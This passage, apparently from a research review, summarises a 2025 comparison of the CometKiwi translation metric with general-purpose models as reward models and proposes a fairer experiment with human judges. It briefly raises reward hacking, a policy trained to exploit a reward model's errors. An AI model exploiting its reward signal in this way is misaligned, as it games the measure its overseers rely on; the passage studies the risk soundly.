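*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares translation metrics with general-purpose models on difficult pairs of translations. CometKiwi, an older and much smaller metric, did about as well as the two best general-purpose models on German and better on Chinese. The test measures accuracy on a fixed set of translations, so it doesn't show whether CometKiwi or the general-purpose models would be harder to exploit for a policy trained to do so.

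None of these studies compared a policy trained against a reward model built from human error marks with a policy trained against one built from human choices, while keeping the outputs, annotators and amount of training the same. A fair test would also need people to judge both policies' new outputs, because an automatic judge could make the same mistakes as the reward model.
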